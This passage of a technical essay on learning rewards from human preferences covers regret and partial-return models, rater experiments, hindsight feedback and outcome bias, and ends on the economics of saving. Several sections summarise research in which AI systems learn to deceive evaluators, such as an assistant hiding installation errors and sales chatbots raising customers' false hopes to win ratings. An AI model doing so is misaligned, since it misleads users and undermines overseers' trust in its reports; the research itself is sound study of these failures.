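Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the evaluator's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how the environment works.

| How the evaluator chooses | Analyst assumes partial return | Analyst assumes cumulative advantage | Analyst assumes bootstrapped return |
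|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

As in the three-state environment, an analyst who assumes partial return can reach the wrong conclusion even if the evaluator's forecasts are perfect. Suppose one clip shows an action with a reward of 0 and ends in a state worth 1, while another shows an action with a reward of 0.5 and ends in a state worth −1. The evaluator prefers the first clip because its total is 1 and the second's is −0.5. If pairs like this come up often enough, the analyst will conclude that the first action has the higher reward. The reward the algorithm learns therefore depends on which clips the analyst showed.

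Assuming that an evaluator has too much foresight can also cause errors. In another example, an agent in a good state gets a slightly negative reward for staying and 0 for moving, but moving takes it to a bad state where it gets −1. An evaluator who counts only the reward within each clip prefers the clip of moving. An analyst who thinks the evaluator was judging by regret will conclude that moving is the best decision, and the agent will move.

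The third row matters most because even the bootstrapped model fails there. Suppose a clip shows the robot pushing left in cell 1 and staying put because there is a wall. An evaluator who judges outcomes sees a wasted step, but one who judges decisions and still believes the row wraps around gives the push full marks, because it was the best move as far as she knows. Her false belief now affects how she judges every such step, and her choices are identical to those of someone who likes the robot to push against the wall, so nobody can tell the two apart from their choices alone. An agent trained on her answers will follow the policy that would be best if she were right, so it can't correct her mistake.

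### What people seem to do

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the trip. Each ordinary move cost 1 or 2 dollars, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of which showed three moves. Of 143 recruits, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, leaving 50 people and 1,812 answers.

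Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. Its prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors roughly correspond to giving the answer a person chose a 56 per cent chance under regret and a 54 per cent chance under partial return. The improvement is modest, and neither model predicts individual answers well.

Knox and colleagues then estimated a weight for each part of regret from the data. With the weight on reward within the clip set to 1, the value of the last state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the first state had a weight of −0.53. Regret would give the first state's value a weight of −1, and the bootstrapped return would give it 0, so people were about halfway between the two. They clearly looked ahead and made some allowance for a bad start.

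The researchers also trained policies on the answers. With about 180 answers or more, the regret and partial return models both always led to a near-optimal policy. With 18 to 90 answers, regret did so more often. A version of the bootstrapped return that used optimal values never did better than regret. In 100 random grids with 3,000 simulated answers each, both models succeeded in 88, only regret in 8, only partial return in 3 and neither in 1. Each model learned from answers simulated under its own assumptions, so regret's lead in these grids doesn't come from describing people better.

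Before relying on the Alignment Theorem, an analyst would most need to know whether people's forecasts are right and whether people judge outcomes or decisions. This study can't answer the first question because the researchers taught participants the rules and removed those who hadn't understood them. It can't answer the second because every move in the game had a certain result.

### What choices cannot reveal

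The partial return model did much worse without the extra answers that Knox and colleagues had collected to improve its performance. With only the first batch of answers, its policy scored −12.7 and the regret model's policy scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

This happens because adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the total for both three-move clips in a pair by 6, so the predicted choice stays the same. But a van that used to lose 1 per move now gains 1, and does best by driving around forever. The extra answers included pairs in which one clip ended early, which shows whether an additional move is good or bad. The analyst still has to assume that the time after the end is worth 0, and evaluators may value it differently if the van could be starting another delivery. The Alignment Theorem also leaves a constant undetermined, but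 it does no harm there because the streams never end.

Comparisons of outcomes are also a poor guide to which risks are worth taking. Suppose a safe route is worth 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. An evaluator who judges by partial return ranks winning first, the safe route second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky route is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. If she answers without noise, the analyst can't tell from her answers which route is better, however many she gives. Noise can help, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap in value between two outcomes is large, so the analyst can estimate the gap from the error rate. But the analyst must then assume exactly how the error rate depends on the gap, which seems a weak basis for a decision about risk. An evaluator who judges by regret avoids the problem, because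 she compares the routes themselves rather than their outcomes.

Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited answers based on regret, an analyst can always find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that this isn't always possible with partial return. The guarantee covers only the optimum, though. In Pitis's cliff example, the agent's objective had the right optimum but misranked the other policies. The proof also assumes that the evaluator can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this is a strong assumption when people want a machine's help because they don't know what to do.

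### When advantage is mistaken for reward

If people do judge by regret and the analyst assumes partial return, the algorithm learns the advantage of each action and treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does surprisingly little harm if the algorithm learns the advantage exactly. Every best action then has a reward of 0, and every other action has a negative reward. A policy can therefore collect at most 0 in total, and only by choosing a best action every time. The optimal policies are the same as before, and the discount factor makes no difference to them.

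Treating value as reward is much more dangerous than treating advantage as reward. In the three-state environment, an agent rewarded for value stayed at the instrumental goal because it collected that state's value again at every step. Advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is already in, so staying put brings no such benefit. With the same numbers (M = 20 and ε = 1/100), each step of staying would score about −1.19. Rewarding the agent for exact advantage has the same effect as potential-based shaping with the true value as the potential.

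A learned advantage is only approximate, and Knox and colleagues trace the resulting harm to loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. If the advantages around a loop should add up to −4 but errors make them add up to 0.2, an agent that doesn't discount the future gains 0.2 per lap and has no reason to stop. The errors matter only if the highest learned advantage in some state isn't exactly 0. The researchers recommend having the agent take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without ever adding the advantages up. This method is simpler and also saves computation, because the agent doesn't need to plan.

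Knox and colleagues reinterpret the training of language models in the same way. Developers often train these models on comparisons of single responses, each of which is a clip with one action. The partial return of such a clip is just its reward, so people's answers contain no information about how much later turns should count. Developers in effect set the discount factor to 0, which ignores later turns even when the conversation continues. On the regret reading, the learned score is an advantage, and a person's rating already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. Choosing the response with the highest score is then right for the whole conversation, but the model's choices also depend on the rater's forecast of how the conversation will go, including any mistakes in it.

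### Changing how people answer

An analyst can try to get people to answer according to a chosen preference model, rather than look for a model that fits their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to work out one of these scores, or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the target score, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

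| Method | Target: partial return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training in one game, then testing in another | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. All the increases in the table are statistically significant, but neither of the small decreases is. In every control group, people agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which supports the earlier finding that people look ahead without prompting.

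Displaying the scores works only as a demonstration, because the analyst must already know the reward function to calculate them. Training is more practical, but regret is hard to compute. Participants who learned regret in one game and then moved to another found it harder to concentrate than those who learned partial return, and rated themselves worse at working out the score. The researchers suspect these participants were tired. The researchers reworded the question only slightly. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, and which path "reflects better decision-making" to encourage regret. The control group said which path they preferred.

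Answers that followed a model more closely usually led to better learned rewards. The main exception was training in partial return, where the learned rewards often failed even though people had followed the rule. The researchers partly attributed this to a shortage of clips that ended early. The results improved when they added 50 artificial answers about such clips.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A good decision could then turn out badly, which separates judging outcomes from judging decisions. When the researchers didn't try to influence the answers, 67.8 per cent agreed with a score based on outcomes, the change in expected return, and 65.9 per cent agreed with regret. With 10 people in the group, that difference is far too small to show which score people were using. Asking about decision-making lowered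 agreement with regret to 61.2 per cent, though not significantly. The researchers also asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They meant this to draw attention to outcomes, but it made the answers significantly more likely under the regret model.

The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences but not their underlying reward function. Their experiments can't test this because they gave participants the reward function at the start. The training looks more like teaching than elicitation. In the partial return group, the researchers corrected participants' practice answers, told them not to pick a path for what it might score later, and finally asked which path had the highest score so far, which is a question about arithmetic. Participants also had doubts about this rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who learned partial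 return rated it 4.2 on average, while those who learned regret rated theirs 6.3.

A narrower question can still be a legitimate way to elicit goals. A doctor who asks how much a treatment hurts, and separately whether the patient expects it to work, isn't teaching the patient what to want. Neither is an analyst who asks about immediate outcomes, provided that people answer from their own goals and the analyst uses a model that matches the question. Teaching people to judge by regret is riskier, because someone has to tell them what the best possible result would have been. This also gives them a belief about the optimal policy, and if the stated result is wrong, everyone will make the same mistake.

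People may also have their own purposes in answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people adjusted their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm. They also cite a 2026 paper by Samantha D'Alonzo, Frauke Kreuter and Serena Booth that treats collecting such answers as survey design, where the wording and layout are part of the measurement. This supports a suggestion that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make themselves, which is to ask the same people more than one kind of question. For example, it takes questions about outcomes to learn that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and questions about decisions to learn that buying the ticket was a mistake.

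Asking people to ignore the future would remove their forecasts from the answers, but it works only if the clips contain something they care about for its own sake. Clips from the delivery game do, because almost every move costs or earns money, but a fragment of a chess game doesn't for someone who cares only about winning.

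## Does judging finished outcomes make preferences independent of the policy?

Someone who cares only about winning can rate a finished chess game from its result alone. If evaluators judged only finished outcome streams, their forecasts would apparently not affect their answers, so learning the best policy would not change those answers.

### The argument

If a decision maker assigns a utility u(h) to every complete history h, and each history records everything she cares about, a policy π affects expected utility only through the probabilities P(h | π). In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, the probability of a history is the product, over all steps, of the environment's probability of producing that observation and the policy's probability of taking that action, given everything that came before. Learning the optimal policy changes her view of the action probabilities and may also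 correct her beliefs about the observation probabilities. Neither appears in u, so she has no reason to rank the histories differently.

In the two-project example, an analyst who had asked her only about finished totals could have worked out the switch from A to B without asking her again.

The argument is valid, but someone can dispute whether people have such a u and whether an evaluator looking at a record would report it.

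### From histories to step-by-step rewards

Bowling and colleagues derive u by applying the four standard axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) to lotteries over histories. An optimiser could use u directly by scoring each history when it ends, but most reinforcement learning algorithms work with a reward at every step. Such rewards always exist in one sense, because each step's reward can be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has already happened, so the agent might need to remember the whole history to compute it.

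To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front of any two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by γ(t). They define strength of preference through lotteries. If γ(t) is 1, someone who is equally likely to hear a superb concert or a dull one must not care which of the two she would have to queue for. The five axioms hold exactly when her utility has the form

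u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

A sensible person can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the market trader only wants to cover a rent of 16 over two days. Earning 6 and then 10 has a utility of 1, and earning 6 and then 6 has a utility of 0. As one-day histories, 10 and 6 both have a utility of 0, since neither covers the rent. Adding a day of 6 before each one turns indifference into a preference. No multiplier can produce that change, because the original difference in utility is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

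Her ranking of finished two-day histories is stable, but no reward based on a single day's takings expresses it. If an analyst rewards each unit earned, the optimiser chooses the wrong load after a first day that brings in 10. Books would bring in 6 and cover the rent for certain, but ice cream, with a 70 per cent chance of sun, brings in 7 on average. The optimiser therefore loads ice cream and misses the rent three times in ten. The analyst can fix this by including the running total in the state and giving a reward of 1 when it reaches 16.

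Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, arrange similar axioms from weaker to stronger.

| Axiom added | What it implies | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes her preference between two futures from the same state | r(t) + m(t) × u(rest), with m(t) above 0 |
| Additivity | She can optimise each part of a stream separately | r(t) + u(rest) |
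| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Chess and freestyle swimming fit the last row because only the result counts, while gymnastics and diving don't because judges score the whole performance. An ordinary sum of rewards requires additivity, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function inferred from a person's choices may be inadequate if that person's preferences don't satisfy additivity.

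With additivity, an analyst who knows a person's preferences over lotteries of streams from one starting state can infer that person's preferences over everything reachable from it. For example, if a lead-in is worth 4 and the same lead-in followed by a certain stretch of events is worth 7, the analyst can infer that the stretch is worth 3 without asking about it in isolation.

Both theories, however, define preferences over finite histories of every length, including ones that stop halfway through a project. The evaluator has to treat such a history as a project that really ended there. If she imagines the project continuing, she is again judging an unfinished outcome, and the reward will include some of the continuation's value. An analyst can prevent this by stating the ending explicitly, for example that the board cancelled the project and nothing more came of it.

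### Lotteries over finished streams

A ranking of finished streams is not enough to determine a utility function. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if someone ranks x above y above z, we still can't tell whether she would prefer y to an even chance of x or z. The order 7, 6, 3 fits both a decision maker who takes a certain 6 and one who gambles on getting 7 rather than 3. Almost every real policy has uncertain results, so we can't choose between policies using a ranking alone.

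The lottery method from the holiday example fills this gap if the prizes are finished streams. If she says that a guaranteed 6 is as good as a 75 per cent chance of 7 and a 25 per cent chance of 3, then 6 has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where 3 has a utility of 0 and 7 has a utility of 1. The question includes the chances, so her answer doesn't depend on what she expects any policy to do.

If she learns that the policy can achieve a better outcome, she then has to answer a new question, but she can keep her old answers. Suppose she learns that a total of 9 is attainable, and says that a certain 7 is as good as an 80 per cent chance of 9 with 3 otherwise. On the new scale, 3 is 0, 9 is 1, 7 is 0.8 and 6 is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Her earlier choice between 6 and the gamble on 7 still stands.

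Pitis objects that arbitrary lotteries over streams are entirely hypothetical, since an agent never chooses between them, and that some streams make no sense as objects of preference, such as a chess game in which someone plays the same opening move forever. The second point is easy to accept, because an analyst can leave out streams that no policy could produce. The first seems too strong here, because a decision maker who chooses between two policies from the same starting point is choosing between two lotteries over streams.

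As with clips, error rates can reveal how large the gaps in value are, even without lotteries. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Joar Skalse and colleagues. If the chance of picking the better of two fully observed streams follows the standard formula for noisy choice, unlimited comparisons reveal the total reward of every stream up to a constant, and therefore the optimal policy.

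Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that how often people choose the worse response is a poor measure of how much the choice matters. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and just as many will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second improvement matters vastly more. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons between responses can always pick the best available language model. In their example, one model wins two prompts by 0.2 each and the other wins a single medical prompt by 100, so counting wins selects the wrong model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes more mildly that comparisons from many people can't exactly identify the response with the highest welfare, but that a policy learned from them may still come fairly close.

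Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which is a less demanding substitute for lotteries. They gathered more than 25,000 of these judgements, and raters reported that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. Rewards fitted to the payments predicted new payments with a squared error 56 per cent lower than rewards fitted to choices. That is encouraging, but the advantage is partly due to fitting and testing on the same kind of judgement. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar matters equally. Because the raters judged single responses, their payments still reflect their forecasts of what each response would lead to.

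### Showing the outcome before asking

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025; published in Findings of ACL, July 2026) applied the idea of judging afterwards to chatbots that advise customers. A customer who rates the advice straight away has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising her hopes.

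Write z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s for the facts about the world, and EU(s, z) for the expected utility of what follows when she acts on z and the facts are s. The paper defines two ways to value the conversation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

In the first formula, b is the customer's own belief about the facts. In the second, P is a simulator's belief, and w is the simulator's information, which leaves out the conversation. The advice still affects the result of both formulas through what she decides to buy.

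Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot convinces her that a cheap set has 8K, so her foresight value is 1. If the simulator gives the set a 10 per cent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A poor simulator might give a 40 per cent chance, which makes the hindsight value −0.2, but the chatbot can't change that value by choosing different words.

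Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, but it can still benefit from them. If the simulator overrates sets with unspecified resolution, a chatbot trained on its evaluations will learn to recommend those sets. This is the optimiser's curse again, with the estimates now coming from the simulator. Separating the simulator from the chatbot protects the forecast from persuasion, but the forecast still needs to be accurate.

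Their theorem concerns how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If she sees N steps after the advice, the events she doesn't see can change the difference in utility between two conversations by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With noisy choice, the probability that she prefers one conversation to the other is then correspondingly close to the ideal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 31 per cent of the largest possible difference after 10 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. With γ at 0.99, it is still 60 per cent after 50 steps. The theorem supports long hindsight when later events matter little, but it bounds only the error from truncation, not errors in a simulation.

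### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to sell goods, recommend restaurants or advise on online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see three options with eight features each, and the customer could learn about them only by asking. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. There were 10,000 training comparisons for each job and 1,200 test cases.

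The true utility of a purchase was −1 if it lacked the feature the customer required. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Buying nothing scored 0. The table gives results for the shop with a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, and both measures in it run from −1 to 1. The PPO training method first learns a reward from the comparisons and then optimises it, while DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

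| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After simulated outcome, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied but with the wrong goods, and PPO did significantly more damage than the other training method. Hindsight feedback kept most of its benefit with the weaker simulator, which was the chatbot's own underlying model and about a tenth the size of the other simulator. The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B for restaurants and courses and found the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

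Then 200 people tried the shop, 100 with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 100 with one trained on hindsight. Each person faced one of ten scenarios, with an assigned requirement, and chose questions to ask from a short menu. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

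| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

All the differences in the last three rows are highly significant. The two chatbots were almost equally popular when a company would normally ask for a rating. With the hindsight chatbot, people's first ratings also correlated with true utility, which suggests that honest advice makes even immediate ratings more informative.

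This is good evidence that hindsight measures a known goal better than foresight does. It is weaker evidence about whether finished outcomes keep goals stable, because the experimenters assigned the goals and nobody could change them. The outcomes were also short enough to report in one sentence, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues accept that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulation.

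The simulation also requires an assumption about what people will do after the advice, so the procedure still depends on a policy. Evaluators will prefer project A if the simulator continues both projects as the decision maker first expected, and project B if it continues them optimally. A record that "A beat B" therefore depends on the policy used. An analyst who also stores the scores of the finished streams can reuse those scores when running the simulator again with a better policy.

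Using real outcomes removes the need for a simulator but requires waiting for them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast 5,120 news events and scored each forecast against what happened. A second model, which never saw the forecasts, decided what had happened from later news. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. But elections and court rulings go ahead whatever a model predicts, while the real outcome of advice can be learned only if someone follows it, and bad advice may do harm before anyone can score it.

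### Lucky recklessness

The trader who gambled on ice cream and got sunny weather had a better day than the one who took books, so an evaluator may conclude that she also made the better choice.

People do make this mistake, even when they know the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life if it succeeded, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. In another experiment, 40 people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a man's thinking when he chose between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. When he gambled, they rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took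 the $200, they rated it at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Good outcomes raised ratings of the decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

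Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey explain that a death on the operating table may suggest that the surgeon knew of a danger the judge doesn't, and that everyone can learn something about the odds from repeated deaths. To rule this out, their cases give the judge all the information the decision maker had.

Outcome bias is an objection to asking evaluators of a finished stream whether the person chose well. They can still be asked how good the day was, and for the lucky trader the correct answer is 10. If they answer only that question, the analyst can combine their scores with the probabilities, and books come out ahead. Recklessness then lowers a policy's score through the low scores of its unlucky streams.

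However, the sample shown to evaluators has to include the unlucky streams. If a policy causes a disaster in one of every 100 runs on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 sampled runs will contain none, in which case the policy will look excellent. An analyst who knows the risk can show evaluators one example of the disaster and weight it by its probability.

Some people also object to recklessness even when nobody gets hurt. The history includes actions, so the evaluator can take them into account, but the same overtaking manoeuvre can be reckless on one road and safe on another. The history therefore also has to include what the driver knew about the road. Otherwise the evaluator will estimate the risk herself, and new information about the policy or the environment can change her verdict.

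### Remembering a stream and living through it

Evaluators who have lived through a stream, or watched a long record of one, judge it from memory. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published an experiment in 1993 in which 32 people went through two trials. In one, they held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. About two-thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra.

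Kahneman explained such choices by a peak–end rule, under which people remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst moment and its last one. If a procedure hurts at level 2 in its first minute and 8 in its second, the rule gives (8 + 8)/2 = 8. Adding a third minute at level 4 lowers the result to (8 + 4)/2 = 6, although the total pain rises from 10 to 14. An optimiser trained on remembered ratings would learn to add mild discomfort to the end of painful procedures. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found that people also largely ignored duration when they rated short films, so watching a recording doesn't fully solve the problem.

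This fault is unrelated to the policy. An evaluator could give the same remembered ratings before and after learning the optimal policy, so the objective would be stable but still wrong.

Kahneman's alternative was to measure experienced utility by asking people how they feel at each moment and adding up the answers. This resolves the cold-water case but weakens the argument about finished outcomes. A patient who hears halfway through that the worst is over feels better, so a rating taken at that moment includes a forecast. A reward based on such ratings would favour telling every patient that the worst is over. Adding up the ratings also assumes that the value of each moment doesn't depend on the others, but a person who says that a good ending redeemed a hard year may mean it. Memory distorts her judgement only if she would withdraw it after seeing the whole record.

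### What the evaluator cannot see

A person judging a finished stream may not see all of it. In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages from the user. A user who sees no errors doesn't know whether the assistant left the system alone or tried the installation, failed, and hid the errors.

They model the user as choosing by expected return given what she observes. For each observed record o, she has a belief B(h | o) about the true history h, and she scores the record as Σ B(h | o) × G(h), where G is the true return. An agent trained on her choices maximises how good its work looks to her. They prove that when what she sees depends only on the true state, an agent that falls short of the true optimum either makes her overestimate its work more often, for example by hiding errors, or gives up true return to correct her underestimates,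 for example by filling the screen with needless logs, or does both.

When a person judging a finished outcome can't see all of it, her belief about the hidden part can depend on what she thinks of the policy. Her preferences can then depend on the policy too, which judging finished outcomes was meant to prevent. Suppose she values an untouched system at 0, a failed installation at −5, and a record in which the assistant stops to ask for help at −1. If she thinks an empty log means an untouched system nine times in ten and a failed installation otherwise, she scores it at −0.5 and prefers it to the request for help. Then she learns that the assistant routinely hides its errors, and she now thinks an empty log means an untouched system only one time in five. She scores it at −4 and prefers the request, although the value she gives each full history hasn't changed.

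Here her preference should change. Lang and colleagues note that if an evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her scores would be right on average even if she saw nothing, though they call this case unrealistic. More practically, the analyst can work out what evaluators believe about hidden events and correct for it. An analyst who knows those beliefs can sometimes recover the returns completely from the evaluators' choices, but in other cases enough ambiguity remains to permit very bad policies.

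The hindsight chatbots had a version of this problem. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. Her hindsight was partial because she learned that her own purchase met the requirement but nothing about the other models. By the researchers' formula, the purchase was worth 770/950, or about 0.81, but she couldn't tell from what she saw that it was worth less than 1. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything, but few real customers could get it.

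The theory of rewards doesn't remove the difficulty either. When a designer sets goals for a separate agent, Bowling and colleagues define those goals as preferences over what the designer observes. If we read this definition literally, an error the designer never observes cannot count against the agent. Evaluators only have histories of what they saw, so they lack the full record of events that the argument for judging finished outcomes requires.

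### The price of reading to the end

A complete record helps only if someone has time to read it. The shop experiment used 10,000 training comparisons. If each required a person to study two records for ten minutes apiece, the full set would take about 3,300 hours, compared with about 56 hours for ten-second clips. A judgment about a long stream also doesn't show which steps made the difference, so the learning algorithm gets less information from each answer.

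Every way of saving time has a drawback. Cutting the stream short is safe only when later events carry little weight, a condition the theorem on hindsight makes precise. A summary leaves things out, and an agent that writes its own summaries can leave out the worst. Splitting the stream into parts works if preferences are additive but can fail otherwise, as with the trader who has rent to pay. Software can do the reading, as it did in the shop example. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and its choice of the better shop matched the majority every time. But ten simple scenarios are too few to show how well it would do on records that people find hard to judge, where it would save the most time.

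Using both complete streams and short clips looks more sensible than using only one. Complete streams take more effort to read, so analysts could reserve them for high-stakes cases and use short clips elsewhere. The clips should preferably be compared in pairs that end in the same state, so that forecasts of what happens next cancel out.

### Expectations that remain

An evaluator judging finished outcomes has no future events to predict, but their preferences can still depend on what they expected. The same outcome of 6 can get a lower score once the evaluator has learned that 7 was attainable. In the shop, the fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 could partly reflect disappointment after a false promise, as well as the loss of the feature itself, and the study can't separate the two.

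The argument still holds formally if we include her expectations in the history, so that "6 after expecting 7" is always worth 4 and "6 after expecting 6" is always worth 6. But then learning about the optimal policy is itself an event in the history. If the analyst wants her scores before she learns about it, she has to predict how a 6 will feel once she knows about the 7, even though judging finished outcomes was supposed to spare her from forecasting.

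Another risk is that the claim becomes empty, because an analyst who may add a new feature to the histories after every reversal can explain away any reversal. The description therefore has to be fixed before anyone tests whether the ranking is stable. Also, once expectations are part of the outcome, an optimiser can raise its score by managing them. If it can deliver only a 6, it scores 4 with a decision maker who has heard about the 7, and 6 with one who never finds out.

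## Should decision makers see what is attainable before they fix an objective?

An evaluator who scores a set of outcomes and then learns that better ones were attainable may no longer agree with her scores. One remedy is to show her what is attainable before anyone fixes the objective. Economists came to this idea when they studied how much a nation should save and found that maximising some reasonable-looking objectives meant saving far more than almost anyone would accept.

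### Saving for people not yet born

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if everyone's enjoyment counts equally no matter when they live. He thought giving less weight to later enjoyment was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. He assumed enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called bliss. The amount saved, multiplied by the utility of an extra pound of spending, should then equal the gap between bliss and present utility.

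In Ramsey's illustration, bliss is 8, a family that spends £200 a year has a utility of 3, and an extra pound is worth about 1/60 to it. A family with an income of £500 should therefore save £300, since 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 8 and 3. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He kept the principle, though later in the paper he also worked out the case where people do discount the future.

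Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, thought economists should see where each criterion for optimal growth led before choosing one, because the problem was too unfamiliar for anyone to choose comfortably otherwise. He therefore ran "logical experiments", in which he applied several criteria to one simple model of an economy and compared the resulting paths. He concluded that nobody can separate the ethical choice of an objective from the study of what is feasible. People who try may search for an optimum that doesn't exist, or adopt one that is open to "unanticipated objections".

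The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives a simple example of a problem with no optimum. An endless series of generations shares a cake that never grows or spoils, and each generation benefits less from each additional slice. If all generations count equally, any unequal division can be improved by evening it out, so only equal shares could be optimal. But an equal share of a finite cake among infinitely many generations is zero, which is the worst possible division. This principle works well for ten generations, so someone who adopted it with ten in mind would have no warning that it fails for infinitely many.

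Koopmans found a less obvious case in a model with a growing population. An optimal path exists if the objective gives equal weight to each generation's utility per head. If larger generations get some extra weight for their size, no optimal path exists, because postponing the benefits of an early sacrifice further always raises the total. Koopmans wrote that the open-ended future seems to impose "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He discussed these findings in a section called "Adjusting preferences to opportunities".

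Ten years later, in his Nobel lecture *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) made the point in more practical terms, saying that most decision makers will first want to know what an objective will make them do. In a passage that *Measuring Sustainable Development Goals Performance* (2022) reprints, he says that economists may invent objectives and should discuss them, preferably after trying them out, but that the final choice belongs to a society's institutions, laws and customs.

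### A saving rate of 97.5 per cent

The best-known recent case is the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Its objective has two ethical parameters. The first, δ, is the yearly rate at which the objective discounts well-being for coming later. The second, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The Review set δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1.

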